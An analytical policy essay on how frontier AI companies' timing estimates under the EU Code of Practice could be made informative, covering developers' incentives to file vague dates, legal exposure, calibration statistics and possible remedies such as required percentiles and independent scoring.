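A company can comply with the Code and still send the AI Office an estimate that nobody can use. An informative estimate would pass a test with five parts. The test is not in the Code, and no regulator has adopted it. It combines what a reader needs to check a forecast with what an official needs to act on one:

1. Rules fixed in advance settle whether the event has happened.
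2. The estimate gives a probability and a date.
3. The company updates it and keeps the old versions.
4. Someone scores it.
5. Some decision depends on it.

Of the five parts, the decision matters most, because even an accurate estimate is a formality if it changes nothing. A rough estimate is worth having if it leads a company to start on its safeguards six months sooner. The other four parts give people a reason to trust the estimate enough to act on it.

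### Applying the test

The best estimate that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published is Anthropic's statement that automated research is plausible "as soon as early 2027". The weakest statement about the future is a Google DeepMind alert, which means that a model may reach a critical level at some foreseeable point. OpenAI's public summary contains no estimate to test, though its unpublished framework may.

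| Part of the test | The Code's wording | Anthropic's sentence | Google DeepMind alert | Proposed industry survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled event | Partly: tiers must be measurable, but the company decides | Partly: the threshold has two definitions | Partly: the company sets a threshold but does not publish it | Only if every company answers about the same event |
| Probability and date | Date or range, with probability optional | Earliest plausible date, no probability | Neither | Not settled |
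| Updates and old versions | Updates and a dated changelog | No record of changes to the forecast | The company may move the alert | New answers twice a year |
| Scoring | None | None | None | Possible, but no published plan |
| Decision | Indirect | Linked to deadlines for safeguards | A closer look at the model | Participants discussed using it in risk assessments |

The Code does best on updates, but even there it has a gap. It requires companies to keep certain documents for at least ten years after a model goes on sale. The list covers the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, but not old frameworks, which contain the estimates.

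The Code also implies a use for the forecast. Each company has to specify which attackers its security should stop, taking into account the "current and expected capabilities" of its models, which requires some view of what its next models will be able to do. However, the security team could form that view without consulting the timing estimate.

The Code therefore allows an informative estimate but does not require one. A company that filled in METR's form carefully would give probabilities and dates for a well-defined event, but a company could arguably also comply by writing "one to five years, assuming continued progress", which would fail most of the test.

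Critics have made several arguments that suggest companies will choose the second approach. Most were writing about safety frameworks in general, so applying their arguments to dates is often an inference.

### Developers define the tiers and declare the crossings

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules that depend on definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Each choice can change when a model appears to reach a higher risk tier. If a company stops testing after two weeks, it may miss an ability that a third week would have revealed, making its forecast that the model would reach the tier later look correct.

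OpenAI makes the forecast, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and chooses how to respond. Tests inform the decision about the threshold, but it also reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, according to OpenAI's public summary. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group then recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee.

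Anthropic has twice changed its rules in ways that show the problem. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, said in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard ten days before it released Claude Opus 4, so that it no longer covered threats from insiders. Anthropic explained that it had changed its view of the risk. Campos thought this might be partly true, but that the company had probably also found the original standard harder to meet than expected.

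The other change concerned ASL-4, the next tier up, which Anthropic promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic had dropped that promise by the time it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that the current one did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that its board has to approve changes. But the newer policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised, which a forecaster would have needed to estimate how far away ASL-4 was.

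Defenders of the Code reply that it limits this freedom. Companies may choose how much risk to accept, but CSET argues that having to define their tiers in advance stops them from changing that choice just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same argument. Campos adds that the Code is harder to game because each detailed measure serves a broader commitment to keep risks acceptable. A company that raised a threshold to postpone crossing it would still have to justify accepting the risk.

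These replies are persuasive when the change is crude but less so when it is small. The Code does not forbid a company from rewording a tier ten days before a release. The company only has to send the AI Office the new version within five business days, which might leave the office three days to object before the release.

### A near date invites questions and a far date can look negligent

Collman, Rogero and Brewer describe developers as "under intense competitive pressure to avoid honest and well-calibrated assessments" in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI. They expect that an honest figure for total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether these companies should exist. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks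 from 2023 and 2025 and found that none provided for assigning probabilities to anything.

If a company estimates that its model will soon reach a dangerous tier, the regulator may ask whether the safeguards are ready, and the company may have to move engineers from products to security. A distant date avoids those questions, but the company looks careless if the model reaches the tier much earlier than estimated.

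An invented example shows when a false date would pay. A company privately sees a 50% chance of reaching the next tier within a year. If it files that estimate, the questions and extra work cost it 3 units. If it files "three years" instead, it pays nothing now. But if the model arrives within the year and someone compares the two dates, the damage to its reputation costs 10 units. With *c* as the chance that anyone makes the comparison:

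expected cost of the false date = 0.5 × c × 10 = 5c

A developer loses less by giving the false date whenever 5c is less than 3, that is, when the chance of a comparison is below 60%. If nobody keeps and checks old estimates, the developer loses more by giving an honest date than a false one.

The company can also file a wide range, such as "one to four years", which is unlikely to be wrong and less likely to prompt urgent questions. It therefore has more incentive to file a vague estimate than a false one, and readers will find it hard to tell deliberate vagueness from real uncertainty.

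Confidentiality weakens the incentive, since an estimate that only the AI Office reads cannot frighten customers. Campos said in 2025 that some developers were probably already estimating their risk levels internally but that nobody published the results "for PR reasons". He considered it extremely valuable for governments to have that information even if the public did not. He was discussing the probability of harm, but the argument also applies to dates. The AI Office's formal requests for information also help. Mätzler notes that the first one, titled "Simple request for information", was not so simple. A company that expects such a request about its forecast has to assume a higher value of *c*.

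Even a biased estimate can be informative, because developers know things that outsiders don't, such as when the next training run will finish and how an unreleased model is scoring. Suppose a company always adds six months to the date it expects, and its filed estimate falls from 30 months to 18 between one version and the next. The AI Office may not know about the extra six months, but it can see that the company now expects the model a year sooner relative to the filing date. The office may therefore learn more from changes in an estimate than from the date itself, provided the company's bias is steady.

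### Vague ranges satisfy the text

Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing important actions, including pausing development. They conclude that current frameworks are better for helping companies learn than for helping outsiders hold them to account. The Code's timing clause gives developers similar discretion.

The assumptions that must accompany an estimate can be easier to check than the predicted date. For example, a company might predict a crossing "between 2027 and 2031" and assume that its next training run will use four times as much computing power as its last and finish in March 2027. The AI Office can't check whether the range was right for years, but in April 2027 it can ask whether the run finished and how much computing power it used. If the run used twice as much as planned, the office has a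 reason to ask for an earlier date.

A company can be vague about its assumptions too, so this reply holds only if the AI Office rejects phrases like "continued progress". The office could reasonably ask for at least the size and timing of the next training run, the latest score on the test that defines the tier, and how fast that score has been rising.

Collman and colleagues argue that sound engineering requires a company to give a number, even if it is a guess, and to update it as the company learns more. This is their answer to the objection companies may raise that a precise probability would be misleading when nobody understands the risk well. They cite NASA, which publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. In response to the worry that outsiders would attack the numbers, they say that allowing such criticism is part of the purpose.

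A developer can give a useful estimate of a date even when it is very uncertain, because probabilities can express that uncertainty. For example, it might estimate a 10% chance of reaching its manipulation tier by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of 2045. That range is imprecise, but the AI Office would learn that the company does not rule out reaching the tier next year.

### Trade secrets, investors and courts

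An estimated date can reveal a company's training plans and expose the company to legal risk. The Code's confidentiality rules do much to protect the plans, but the legal risk is harder to address.

The EU's confidentiality rules bind the authorities that receive the estimate, but they would probably not stop an American court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy of the framework in a lawsuit. A claimant could use an accurate date as evidence that the company foresaw the risk, and a date that was much too late as evidence of carelessness. A wide range of dates would be less useful to the claimant in either case.

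Stelling and colleagues note that it "remains legally unclear" what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework under California's law. A cautious lawyer will therefore want an estimate to contain as little as possible.

Investors may welcome the same news that worries a regulator, so a company has reason to tell shareholders that its models will soon automate research and to tell the AI Office that the matching risk tier is years away. American securities law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering, so a company going public has to be especially careful that its statements agree. The AI Office can compare each timing estimate with what the company has told investors, which requires no special access.

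Vague estimates also carry legal risks. A company that signed the Code and then filed a meaningless estimate would struggle to show that it took the risk seriously. If a forecast turns out to be wrong, the best evidence that it was reasonable is a record, made at the time, of the data and assumptions behind it. The legal risk is a good reason to document estimates well, though I expect many companies' lawyers will conclude the opposite.

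### What the company learns from writing one

An estimate could be useful even if the AI Office never read it. The stated purpose of forecasting in METR's template is to have safeguards in place in time. One condition for releasing a model in its biology tier is that thousands of hours of attempted attacks have failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any question. Ten testers working 35 hours a week would need almost nine weeks to complete 3,000 hours, and they would have to repeat some of the work if they found a flaw. Someone who has to write down when a model will reach the tier is more likely to notice that testing must start two or three months earlier.

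This benefit depends on who writes the estimate. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the public framework and considers which factors should inform the yearly assessment, although safety staff can propose changes. Lawyers are the right people to check compliance, but they do not schedule training runs. If they write the estimate from a template shortly before the deadline, the engineers may learn nothing from it.

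The Code suggests someone better placed to write the estimates. Under its rules on responsibility, a large company is presumed to comply if, among other things, it assigns the monitoring of systemic risk to an executive who does not also run research or products. That person could see the training plans but would not be responsible for a launch. But Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in twelve companies' frameworks and found a median score of zero, with only Anthropic documenting a similar position. Some companies may have created the role since then.

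It is plausible that the estimates help developers plan internally, but this is undocumented. The public frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not describe any plan that changed because of an EU timing estimate.

### Would 80 forecasts a year reveal who is accurate?

If ten developers answered questions on the four specified risks twice a year, the proposed industry survey would collect 80 forecasts annually. Even with that much data, it would probably take much longer than a year or two to find out whether developers are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

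The two answers that a company gives about the same risk in one year mostly concern the same event, so the 80 forecasts cover only about 40 events. Those events are also related. Developers use similar chips and methods, and when one of them finds a better way to train models, the others often follow. If *n* outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth only this many independent ones:

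independent equivalent = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation is 0.5, ten developers' outcomes on one risk provide as much information as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent outcomes. The four risks together give about seven a year. Even that is too high, because it treats progress in hacking as unrelated to progress in AI research.

Suppose every forecast states a probability of 80%, and the organisers want to measure the true rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. They need about 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 61 independent outcomes. The waiting time depends on the correlation and on how many forecasts resolve each year:

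| Correlation between developers | Independent outcomes a year | Years needed if all resolve within a year | Years needed if a third do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 13 | 38 |

The correlations are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for risk tiers. But with any realistic figure, measuring calibration would take several years, and by then the companies will have changed their tiers, tests and forecasting staff. Regulators should therefore not expect precise calibration figures from these estimates.

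Large errors could become apparent much sooner. If the companies put the chance of reaching a higher tier at 5% for each of the four risks, and models reached it for three of them within a year, nobody would need to wait for more data to see that the estimates were badly wrong. Comparing companies would also take less time than judging the whole industry, because a sudden advance affects all their forecasts at once and leaves the differences between them visible.

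### Comparing the remedies

Five changes could make the estimates more useful:

| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common tier definitions | Rules for settling the event, and comparison between companies | A poor definition would affect everyone |
| Required percentiles | Probability and date | Numbers may look more certain than they are |
| Scoring by a third party | Accountability for past estimates | Few outcomes, and the company controls the evidence |
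| Delayed publication | Access to old versions | Legal exposure remains |
| Short-term indicators in place of dates | Faster checking | A test score may not correspond to danger |

Common tiers would make estimates easiest to compare, but they would also be the hardest to agree on. Martino Lena proposes a milder change, a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. For timing estimates, the AI Office could go a little further and ask every company to forecast when its models will reach a few shared markers, alongside its own tiers. METR's sample threshold for cyber offence has a suitable form, because it is based on how many hours a task takes an expert. If each company estimated when its models would pass 100, 300 and 1,000 hours on the same set of tasks, the office could compare the dates directly.

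Percentiles would be much simpler to introduce. Companies could use the three figures in METR's form, and the European Commission has recently published detailed advice on another part of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who manages risk inside a company by examining their wording, context and purpose and comparing them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It also gives companies a checklist. A similar report on the timing clause could recommend percentiles, list the assumptions every estimate should include and explain how to treat redrawn tiers.

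Scoring would reward honesty, at least in principle. If a company truly believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, its expected Brier score is:

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The company cannot change the second term, so it gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, which makes the first term zero. This works only if the company cares more about the score than about the trouble that reporting a near date would cause. It also assumes that the company cannot influence the result, but developers currently declare for themselves when their models have reached a higher tier. An outside scorer would therefore need enough access to judge the models independently. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading developers, and such a team could make that judgement.

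Publishing estimates after two years would let outsiders help score them. By then the training plans behind an estimate would usually be out of date, so competitors would gain little from them. The AI Office could withhold anything still sensitive and publish only the percentiles and the tier definition. Companies would probably resist even this, because a claimant could use a published estimate in court more easily than one they first had to obtain.

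Predictions about short-term indicators would give results soonest. The Code already requires an updated Model Report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. Each report describes how future models may differ, and the company could add the scores it expects on named tests six months later. If ten developers each predicted five scores for each of the four risks twice a year, they would produce 400 predictions a year, each of which could be checked after six months.

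Correlation would again make these predictions far less informative than the same number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 predictions about one risk in one round would be equivalent to fewer than two independent predictions, and a year's predictions to about 16. That would still be enough to estimate calibration in about four years instead of at least eight. The organisers could also learn more from each result, because they could measure how far the predicted score was from the actual one.

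Companies should give these indicators as well as the dates, because a company could predict every test score correctly and never work out when its next safeguards have to be ready. Requiring percentiles would be the best first change because it would take little extra work and would make each company state its 10% date. That date matters most for safety, because a company that prepares only for the median will be late about half the time if its forecast is sound.
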